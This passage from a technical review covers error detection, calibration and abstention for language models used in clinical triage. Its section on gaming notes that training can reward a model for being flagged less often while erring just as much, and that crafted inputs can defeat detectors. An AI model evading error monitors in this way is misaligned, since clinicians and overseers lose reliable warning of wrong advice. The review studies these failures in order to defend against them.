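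They also tested strict error limits. For targets from 5% to 30%, they chose the loosest threshold that met the target on the 150 calibration questions, then measured how far the test error rate was from the target. Their main example is Ministral on BioASQ. With entropy scores alone, the system could get its error rate below 15% only by answering very few questions. With the combined scores, it got below 15% while still answering a useful share of them.

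Much of that improvement is over the weaker baseline, log-probability. In the same example, adding the probe to log-probability cut the average distance from the target from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points, while adding it to semantic entropy cut the distance only from 7.1 to 6.1. Across all models on TriviaQA and BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy brought the error rate closer to the target in four combinations of model and dataset and moved it further away in four. The results for MedicalQA are hard to interpret because a system that answered nothing received the same score as one that answered everything.

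### Stronger baselines and smaller gains

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided the problem with the combined classifier by training it on scores from classifiers that had not seen the question being scored. Their output baseline was also much stronger. It combined the answer, its length and format, the full text, the question, token scores, and measures of agreement between repeated answers.

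The experiments tested the model on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, it had to recall the catalogue number of a known weakness or attack technique, and in the other it answered multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
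| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the recall task, hidden states had an excellent AUROC but added almost nothing to output confidence. The multiple-choice results are a better guide to triage, because a recall answer counted as wrong only if it included a catalogue number that doesn't exist, and the same invented numbers could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the number reached an AUROC of 0.983.

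Even there, the gain from hidden states depended on the baseline. Llama tends to explain its choice, and when Li and colleagues added that explanation to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the token scores and the agreement measures, the gain grew but the final detector got worse, so a large gain can be a sign of a poor baseline.

An AUROC gain of 0.039, from 0.769 to 0.808, is still useful. If a model gets 10% of cases wrong and the target error rate is 5%, that gain raises coverage from about 71% to 79%, under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for conformal thresholds. Clinicians would then have to read about 21 cases in 100 instead of 29.

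Other comparisons use fewer output scores, and their results depend on which scores they use. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four models whether supplied answers to medical exam questions were correct. A probe beat token entropy and the agreement between sampled answers by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC, but it only matched P(True), here the probability of "yes" as the model's next token. The probe and P(True) used the same prompt, so neither had a computational advantage.

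In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), however, probes beat both log-probability and P(True) overall, across three models and three sets of questions. P(True) can take little extra compute even when the answer is long. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) added the checking question directly after the model's answer, so the model didn't have to process the earlier text again. This cut the extra tokens to process by 88% and left the confidence scores about as well calibrated.

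Internal signals seem most useful when a model is confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for the output scores. The paper reports that internal signals beat outputs only on this kind of question, not in general. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found something similar with deliberately corrupted reasoning: probes detected the corruption, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

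The two results may not hold in deployment. The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* learned from matched pairs of right and wrong answers that the researchers supplied, but a clinic would have to detect errors in advice the model wrote itself.

### What attributions add

Nobody seems to have compared attribution spread with semantic entropy on the same model and questions. In the closest test, Snyder and colleagues trained separate classifiers on four kinds of input. Across their 24 combinations of model and question set, AUROC averaged 0.48 for integrated-gradients attributions, 0.65 for the probabilities of the first token, 0.71 for attention and 0.72 for hidden activations. Attributions therefore did worse than first-token probabilities, an output score that needs no extra computation.

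That comparison used all the attributions, not just their entropy. Snyder and colleagues also looked at entropy alone. On average, it was slightly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on TriviaQA, but lower for wrong answers on questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces.

In the same study, a classifier that combined all four inputs averaged 0.62 with the three larger models, below the 0.65 for token probabilities alone. A classifier that does worse than one of its own inputs has trained badly, so this result is weak evidence about whether attributions add anything.

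Snyder and colleagues included SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 others sampled from the same model. Its AUROC averaged about 0.53. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the answers nearly identical and leaves little disagreement to measure. A small check at a temperature of 1.0 did no better, though both versions compared wording or general similarity rather than grouping answers by meaning.

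A different attribution score added value when tested. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied why models solve "44 + 22" far more reliably than "forty-four plus twenty-two". They computed attributions for internal units on problems written in digits and kept the top 1%. For each problem written in words, they added up the attributions on those units. Models were almost always wrong when the total was low, and were right more often, but far from always, when it was high.

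For Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues put this total into one regression with two probes, the answer's log-probability and next-token entropy. The total still helped predict which answers were right. In English it explained 11.0% of the variation, about the same as entropy at 11.9%. In Spanish the total explained 5.3% and entropy 20.4%, and in Italian the total explained 6.0% and entropy 11.1%.

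This is good evidence that attributions can contain information the output lacks. However, the score measures where attribution falls, not how widely it spreads. It also requires a version of the task that the model already does well and a counterpart to every problem with plus and minus swapped. A patient's message has no obvious counterpart of this kind.

### Turning a score into a probability

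A clinic may want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, as well as which answers are riskiest. To estimate that likelihood, someone has to map attribution entropy to a probability of error, using cases with known answers.

Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve. For a score s, it fits two numbers, A and B, to the labelled cases:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

Suppose the fit gives A = −4 and B = 3. An attribution entropy of 0.51 then corresponds to a 72% chance that the answer is right, and an entropy of 1 corresponds to a 27% chance. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same formula to convert an entropy over sampled answers.

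Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead. Suppose five equal groups of cases, in order of rising entropy, have accuracies of 90%, 70%, 80%, 40% and 50%. If accuracy should fall as entropy rises, the second and fourth groups are out of order. The method merges each with the group after it, which gives 90%, 75%, 75%, 45% and 45%. It can fit more shapes than Platt scaling, but it needs more data to fit them reliably.

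Isotonic regression requires deciding beforehand whether errors come with diffuse or concentrated attribution, whereas in Platt scaling the labelled cases settle this by determining the sign of A. Neither can help if errors occur at both extremes, because in both methods the probability can only rise or only fall as the spread increases. Platt scaling would then set A close to zero and give every case about the same probability, which would not help in deciding which cases to defer.

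Ma and colleagues found that both mapping methods greatly reduced calibration error on maths problems from the same dataset they were fitted on, and that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples. But *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found isotonic regression unstable on small samples for scores that included semantic uncertainty. Internal signals need mapping too, since Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores from their medical probe were severely miscalibrated. None of these studies calibrated attribution entropy.

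Probes that rank answers equally well can still differ in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, one probe design was persistently overconfident, while another ranked answers just as well and was much better calibrated.

Recalibrating stated confidence can also remove an apparent advantage of internal signals. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after isotonic regression, a model's stated confidence had calibration errors competitive with a probe's. Comparing a trained probe with raw stated confidence would not have shown this.

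Platt scaling doesn't improve abstention if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, and it kept that order for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Cruder mappings can make abstention worse. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), sorting scores into bins reduced the calibration error but worsened the AUROC.

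### Calibrating a classifier with explanations

Attributions can also help calibrate a model during training. In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with a penalty that applied when an example the model got wrong had a larger attribution score than one it got right. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this reduced BERT's calibration error from 2.54% to 1.11%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number after training, did nearly as well at 1.14%, and using both methods reduced the error to 0.64%.

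The attribution score resembles a measure of spread. It uses a softmax to turn the attributions into shares, takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and multiplies the result by the model's confidence. The root is larger when the shares are concentrated, but the softmax flattens small differences. The root is 0.53 for attributions of (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.50 for four equal ones. The penalty may therefore work mainly by reducing confidence in wrong answers. The main comparison does not test this because it has no version that penalises confidence alone.

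Ye and Durrett ran a better test of what attributions add in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021). They took a RoBERTa model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages and tested it on three other sets of questions. For each set, they trained a classifier on 500 labelled examples to predict whether the model's answer was right. The baseline classifier used the probabilities of the five likeliest answers, text lengths, and counts of each type of word. The full version added the total attribution to each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question.

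The results are areas under a curve of answer quality against coverage, where higher is better:

| Test set | Top probability alone | Baseline without attributions | With attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a misleading sentence added | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Attributions helped on all three datasets, and the baseline was fair because it had the same training examples and word types. The gain was large on the dataset where a sentence had been added to fool the model, but only one or two points on the other two. The large gain fits the argument from bad reasons, since a model that has taken its answer from the misleading sentence may still be confident.

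Those gains also required much more computation. The attribution method, LIME, runs the model on many copies of each input with some words masked, and the baseline was not given the same amount of computation. *CATfOOD* (2023) extended the approach to attributions from attention and gradients, which need fewer runs. The classifiers in both papers use the attribution to particular words or kinds of word. Attribution entropy would be easy to add as another input, and would show whether the spread of attribution adds information beyond its location.

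## How each method holds up when the data change

Distribution shift occurs when a method is used on data that differ from the data it was fitted on. A clinic that starts to receive a new kind of message has no labelled examples of it, whereas Ye and Durrett had 500 from each new set of questions they tested. The clinic's probe, calibration curve and threshold all come from older cases, so they are least reliable on the inputs where abstention matters most.

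### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Abstaining on anything unlike the older cases could withhold correct answers and still miss errors on common cases. The case of the man with asthma describes a common illness in ordinary English, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged it.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 messages, and is wrong twice as often on unfamiliar ones:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
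|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar messages | 810 | 90 |
| 100 unfamiliar messages | 80 | 20 |

A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar messages has an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity but only 0.55 for errors. If the system abstains on the flagged messages, it withholds 80 right answers and avoids 20 of the 110 errors, which lowers the error rate from 11% to 10%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. Its accuracy on the images it accepts is excellent, but it is no use to a hospital that has just bought the scanner.

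The early tests of attribution-based confidence and GAIA mostly measured how well a score detects unfamiliar images, so they provide little evidence about errors. Such scores also have problems as measures of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on uncertainty wrongly flag ambiguous inputs as unfamiliar, and that detectors based on internal features wrongly treat distance from the training data as unfamiliarity. Larger models and more data did not remove either problem.

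Some evaluations avoid the distinction by counting every answer to an unfamiliar input as an error. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, where they test systems with two thresholds, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely errors. This makes sense when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe, because no digit is right. In triage, it would exaggerate the value of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a patient who sends an unusual message still needs a right answer. Even by this measure, using two scores instead of one helped only marginally when the new images resembled the training data.

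Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that detectors designed for unfamiliar images are consistently worse than an image classifier's maximum probability at ranking its errors. To supplement that probability, their method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the network's internal features vary most, then measures how far the remainder is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A single weight, tuned on ordinary photographs, combines this distance with the maximum probability.

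CANARY matched or improved on maximum probability in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve. It helped most on natural changes in the photographs and least where maximum probability already ranked errors well. For two versions of the same network, the gains in AUROC were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

Comparing each image with its predicted class was important. When Shin and Kim used all the training images instead, the benefit on one set of difficult photographs shrank, and for one network it became a loss. If a network labels a photograph "banana", it is more useful to know that the photograph is unusual for a banana than that it is unusual among all the training images.

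### Internal signals on unfamiliar images

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors can miss conspicuous changes. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. Most detectors did better on red marks than on black or green ones, even though red marks look more like lesions and so should be harder to detect.

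An experiment with chest X-rays supports the idea that a detector's performance depends on which features the network has learned. The heart is bright in these images, and a detector based on the network's internal features was better at spotting added bright squares than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, the detector became better at spotting dark squares.

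Across the skin photographs, detectors that use hidden layers had an AUROC that was on average 7.1 points lower for other colours than for lesion-like ones. The drop was 1.5 points for detectors that use the output or the layer just before it. This drop may be smaller partly because the second group's AUROC was often lower to begin with. For example, GAIA-A, which Anthony and colleagues put in that group, had an AUROC of about 0.5 for colour charts of any colour.

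The marks also caused errors. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. But the loss of accuracy for a colour was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well a standard feature-based detector detected that colour. Removing the internal directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between colours, but finding those directions required examples of coloured marks, so a hospital would have to know roughly what kind of change to expect.

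### Internal signals in new languages and tasks

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested whether an error detector trained in one language works in another. They had six models answer questions from TruthfulQA in English and in Arabic translation. For each answer, they measured how hidden states and attention changed from layer to layer, added some token probabilities, and trained a small network to predict whether the answer was wrong. These are the AUROCs:

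| Model | Arabic answers, trained on Arabic | Arabic answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
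| Aya 23 8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |

Alansari and colleagues seem generous in concluding that the signals transfer for most models. The average loss was 0.12 on Arabic answers and 0.13 on English ones. Phi-4-mini's detector lost almost nothing, SILMA's was worse than guessing in both directions, and Aya's transferred well in only one direction. Transfer was also easier than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers rescaled the measurements for each language using the unlabelled test answers. A clinic could do this only after collecting a batch of answers in the new language.

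Another test kept the language the same but changed the questions, using an Arabic set called HalluScore. For four of the six models, a detector trained on the translated TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because some detectors trained on HalluScore had little to learn from. Judging by the F1 scores, Phi-4-mini got about 96% of the HalluScore questions wrong, so its detector had few right answers to train on, and the test set had only about nine right answers.

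The broadest test of probes on new tasks is by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, who trained more than 2,000. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 0 if a system abstains at random and 1 if it abstains on the worst answers first. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B on short answers, averaged over three sets of questions:

| What the probe was trained on | Hidden-state probe | Attention-based probe | Probability of the answer (no training) |
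|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The hidden-state probe beat the answer's probability only on the dataset it was trained on. The last column stays the same because the probability uses no training data, which doesn't mean it works equally well on every kind of question. On long answers, such as summaries, the probability was no better than chance, while the probe scored 0.32 on its own dataset and at most 0.12 after a shift. The probe's drop was smaller when another language model judged the answers.

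Probes trained on the new data worked again, so the hidden states still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed. Some design choices made probes more robust, such as using a middle layer instead of the last or averaging over all the tokens of the answer. These choices often made little difference on familiar data, so a developer who tests only on that data could easily choose a less robust probe.

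Stacey and colleagues also tried a hybrid that relies more on the answer's probability the further an input is from the probe's training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57. The hybrid makes good use of a measure of unfamiliarity by using it to decide which error score to trust rather than whether to abstain.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a detector for BioMistral 7B that scored 0.954 on the questions it was trained on, which were about research abstracts, and 0.474 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Changing the model caused a similar drop in *CHORD* (2026), where three kinds of trained detector did well on the model they were trained on and fell close to chance on two others of similar size. A clinic whose supplier replaces the model should therefore expect to retrain its detector.

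Detectors transfer better between similar tasks. A probe in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) kept nearly all its value when it moved from school maths to olympiad problems, and beat the untrained alternatives. Probes trained on TriviaQA in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of factual questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. Small neural networks mostly transferred better than simpler linear probes, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found for unanswerable questions, so simplicity alone doesn't ensure that a detector transfers. The attribution-graph detector of Zhao and colleagues also transferred poorly, even between kinds of reasoning.

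A probe can also keep ranking answers well while its probabilities become wrong. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that were well calibrated on a collection in which 34.9% of answers contained made-up content, but not on parts of it with other rates. Suppose that half the answers scoring 50% in that collection contain made-up content, and that the distributions of scores for answers with and without such content stay the same. In a set where only 10% of answers contain made-up content, about 17% of those scoring 50% would contain it. A clinic that deferred every answer above 50% would defer many it didn't need to.

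### Output uncertainty after a shift

Scores read from outputs can have the same calibration problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a clinic's new patients have harder cases, a fixed threshold on stated confidence will therefore let through more errors than before.

Classifiers that combine several output scores seem fairly robust to small changes in the data. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers on scores such as semantic entropy, token probabilities and stated confidence from four closed models. When they moved a classifier to a related dataset, for example from one set of maths problems to another, its AUROC fell by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.03.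 The moved classifiers still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 comparisons, even though the researchers had chosen that score using the test data.

These changes were much milder than the ones that made Stacey and colleagues' probes fail. Chauhan and colleagues did not test a move from maths to factual questions, or from one model to another, and they warn that losses could be much larger in those cases. The results show that a clinic could probably move such a classifier between similar groups of patients, but not that outputs are generally more robust than internal signals.

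A calibration method that learns from token probabilities can also do poorly when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence using agreement between a model's answers. When the language changed, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant that learned from token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when the maths problems changed, apparently because the relation between probability and agreement differs between datasets.

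### Why a conformal guarantee can fail

Conformal guarantees hold for any data distribution, but not if that distribution changes after calibration (*From Approximation to Emergence*). They require exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, as it is for independent cases from one unchanging population. This condition fails if different patients start using the system, a developer updates the model, or a new guideline changes the right answer.

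*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models with a target inclusion rate of 0.90. The average inclusion rate was 0.902 when calibration and testing used the same model settings. The guarantee didn't hold under other settings, even though the questions came from the same source.

A guarantee about the error rate among answers can fail just because the mix of patients changes. Take the earlier threshold that accepted 300 calibration answers, 6 of them wrong. Suppose they divide as follows:

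| Accepted calibration answers | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Everything else | 270 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Total | 300 | 6 | 2% |

The upper bound was 3.9%, so the threshold met a 5% target. If asthma cases then rise from a tenth of accepted answers to half, the expected error rate rises to 5.6% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.1%). The system now misses its target, although the model is no less accurate on either kind of case.

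In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models to predict details of supply-chain orders, such as payment terms. Lee calibrated prediction sets on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a target inclusion rate of 90%, and then tested them on later orders. Across eight tasks with the same dates, the inclusion rate fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for a shift flagged all eight tasks but were almost useless for predicting which would have the largest drops.

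The spread of attribution was a better guide. Before the test period, Lee measured the average share of each model's attribution that went to its most important feature. Models with a larger top-1 share tended to have a larger loss later, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over the eight tasks and 0.85 over 16 tasks from nine fields. A model that depends on one feature is vulnerable if that feature's values change, as transaction numbers do. Entropy was less informative. Its correlation was 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with only eight tasks.

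This is some of the best evidence that attribution spread can warn of failure, but it concerns whole models. It might help a clinic choose which model to distrust after the data change, but not which patients to defer. The result came from gradient-boosted trees, and the correlation was only 0.43 for neural networks.

### Adjusting the guarantee

If a clinic knows how its mix of patients has changed, it can reweight the calibration cases. Weighted conformal methods give each case x the weight

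$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such cases are now. In the example, each accepted asthma case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each other case gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted error rate is then 5.6%, the correct figure for the new mix, and the clinic can choose a stricter threshold. The cost is precision, because so much now depends on 30 asthma cases. By a standard formula, the 300 weighted cases contain about as much information as 108 unweighted ones.

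The method assumes that the weights are right and that the error rate for each kind of case hasn't changed. It can't help if a new guideline makes old answers wrong. It also can't help with a kind of case that is missing from the calibration data, because there is nothing to reweight. Other versions assume that the mix of right answers has changed, for example because more patients need emergency care, but that patients who need a given kind of care look the same as before.

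Lee also describes work by Barber and colleagues that handles more general changes by bounding how far the inclusion rate can fall. If the distribution of scores changes by at most 0.15 in total variation, meaning that no event becomes more than 15 percentage points more or less likely, a 90% inclusion rate can't fall below 75%. This bound is useful only if the clinic has a reliable upper limit on the change.

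Online methods make no such assumption and adjust the threshold as results arrive. The best-known version, adaptive conformal inference, updates the allowed error rate after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, err is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 if not, and γ controls how fast the allowed error rate adjusts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

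This method keeps the long-run average near the target even if the data keep changing, but it doesn't protect the patients who arrive just after a change. It also requires the right answer for every case soon after the prediction, and a clinic may never learn what happened to a patient whom the system told to wait. In Lee's experiments, the method restored the inclusion rate under severe shift, but the prediction sets became much less informative. A triage system that defers whenever a set has more than one option would defer far more often.

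### What an operator can do

The easiest check is to monitor the flag rate, the share of cases the system defers. If the rate is normally 20%, chance alone would rarely take it outside 17.5% to 22.5% in a week with 1,000 cases, so a week at 30% means something has changed. A fall also needs investigation. In the tasks where Lee's prediction sets failed worst, the models became more confident, so a threshold on confidence would have deferred fewer cases as errors increased.

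A new guideline can change the right answers without changing the messages or the model's scores, so the flag rate can stay steady while the system makes more errors. Detecting those errors requires labels that reflect the new guideline. Clinicians already see the deferred cases, but those don't show how often the system is wrong when it answers, so the clinic also needs experts to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

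If experts check 100 unflagged answers a week, the clinic could investigate whenever five or more are wrong. At the original error rate of 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 5% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 5.6%, the rule would detect the problem in about two thirds of weeks, and the chance of missing it three weeks in a row would be about 4%.

The clinic can use the same labels to recalibrate. If the score still ranks errors above right answers, a new threshold may be enough. If its AUROC has fallen close to 0.5, as it did for several of the detectors that changed language, the clinic has to retrain the detector or replace it. Output scores have an advantage in retraining, because Chauhan and colleagues found that a simple classifier on them often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, while Stacey and colleagues trained each probe on 1,800.

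For a group with no labels yet, such as a clinic's first Arabic-speaking patients, the safest course is to defer every case to clinicians and record the model's answers without acting on them. Comparing those answers with the clinicians' decisions would provide the first calibration data.

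## Whether the signals can be gamed

A detector can fail by accident when the patients or language change, but it can also fail because someone benefits from the failure. A person can craft an input that makes the system answer, or abstain, when it shouldn't. Training can reward a model for being flagged less often, even if it makes just as many errors. The organisation that runs the system can also pick whichever threshold or measure looks best.

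Crafted inputs are probably the smallest worry in triage, since few patients gain from bad advice. The developer's and the clinic's incentives are harder to avoid, because every deferral takes up a clinician's time and both save money when fewer cases are flagged.

### Attributions that the answers do not determine

Attribution spread is vulnerable to gaming because it can change while a model's answers stay the same. Suppose every patient message in a dataset mentions both breathlessness (x₁ = 1) and low oxygen (x₂ = 1), or neither. One model scores the need for emergency care as 2x₁ and another as x₁ + x₂, so both give 2 to every patient with the symptoms and 0 to everyone else. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives patients with the symptoms attributions of (2, 0) under the first model and (1, 1) under the second. The normalised entropy is therefore 0 under the first and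 1 under the second. A rule that defers cases with diffuse attributions would send all of these patients to a clinician under the second model and none under the first, yet no test of the models' answers on this dataset could show which model is better.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any classifier with two classes, another exists that predicts the same label for every input but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. This is possible because the label depends only on which side of a boundary the input falls, so the slope of the score can change away from the boundary without changing any label. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), two models can even behave identically around an input and still receive very different attributions there. This can happen with integrated gradients because its attributions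 also depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

These proofs show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models with identical predictions had attributions that favored different features in more than a third of cases. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions receive 38% of the attribution in one model and age receives 42% in the other. These largest shares are similar, so attributions can differ in which feature matters most without differing much in spread.

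*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes fixing the list of concepts, the baseline and the way contributions add up before training. Scores from different training runs would then be comparable, but two runs could still divide the same evidence differently among the concepts.

Output confidence can also change while the answers stay the same, but anyone with labelled cases can check whether it is calibrated. Attribution entropy has no correct value to check against, so a developer has to remeasure how it relates to errors after every change to the model.

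### Crafted inputs and robust guarantees

Yang and colleagues designed their detector to catch deliberate tampering by flagging images whose pixel attributions vary unusually. They report that it remains competitive even when the attacker has complete access to it. Such claims have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose authors had already tried to test them against informed attackers. Some evaluations of detectors for language models include no such test. For example, *Did you lie?* (2026), which compares lie detectors, acknowledges that it put them under no adversarial pressure.

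A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, which a crafted input does not. Robust conformal methods restore the guarantee for changes up to a fixed size r. If X is the original input and X̃ is the version the system receives, the prediction set satisfies

$$P(Y \in C_r(\tilde X)) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert \tilde X - X \rVert \le r$$

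*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds the most favourable score each option could get from any input within r of the one received. The method includes an option if its bound passes the threshold. Because the original input is within r of the received one, the robust set contains every option in the ordinary set for the original input, so it includes the right option at least as often as the ordinary set does.

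The earlier threshold admits every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If no allowed change can move a probability by more than 0.10, the robust set admits every option with at least 0.05. In the earlier example, a model gave the man with asthma 0.90 for seeing a doctor within 48 hours and 0.08 for the emergency department, so the ordinary set contained only the wrong option. The robust set would contain both, and his case would go to a clinician. But a clinician would also get the case of a patient with a sprained ankle for whom the model gave 0.93 to the right option and 0.06 to another.

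The loss of coverage can be severe. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, report that an earlier robust method gave sets containing every label, so a system that answers only when one option remains would never answer. They also found that its guarantee was flawed in practice. Their own methods made the sets up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. Even the largest reductions would shrink full sets only to about 2 of 10 labels, 18 of 100 and 59 of 1,000.

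Later work tries to tighten the bounds, since looser bounds produce larger sets. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes them with tools for verifying neural networks, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. The calibration and training data may need protection too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method that also protects against corrupted training examples by combining models trained on separate parts of the data.

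These guarantees suit images better than messages, because a "small" change to a message is hard to define. Changing an oxygen saturation from 98% to 88% alters one character but may change the right answer. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* also covers yes-or-no features, with limits on how many can be switched on or off, which might work for a symptom checklist.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

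Some of the pressure on a model comes from the way developers grade it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the others has a one-in-four chance of being right:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score for accuracy | Score if a wrong answer costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −50 |
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

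*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proves that abstaining never gives the best expected score when a model is graded on accuracy alone. Training on this score therefore discourages the model from answering "I don't know", however uncertain it is.

The penalty of 4 comes from *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026). Under it, answering raises the expected score only if p − 4(1 − p) is positive, so p, the probability of being right, must be above 0.8. The paper scored commercial systems by this rule without giving them the rule, so it measured how readily they abstained by default. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right.

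Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, with a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four open models. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with that line, and by 5.5 points without it.

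The models also barely used the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. A model can therefore abstain often because of the wording, without weighing its confidence against the threshold.

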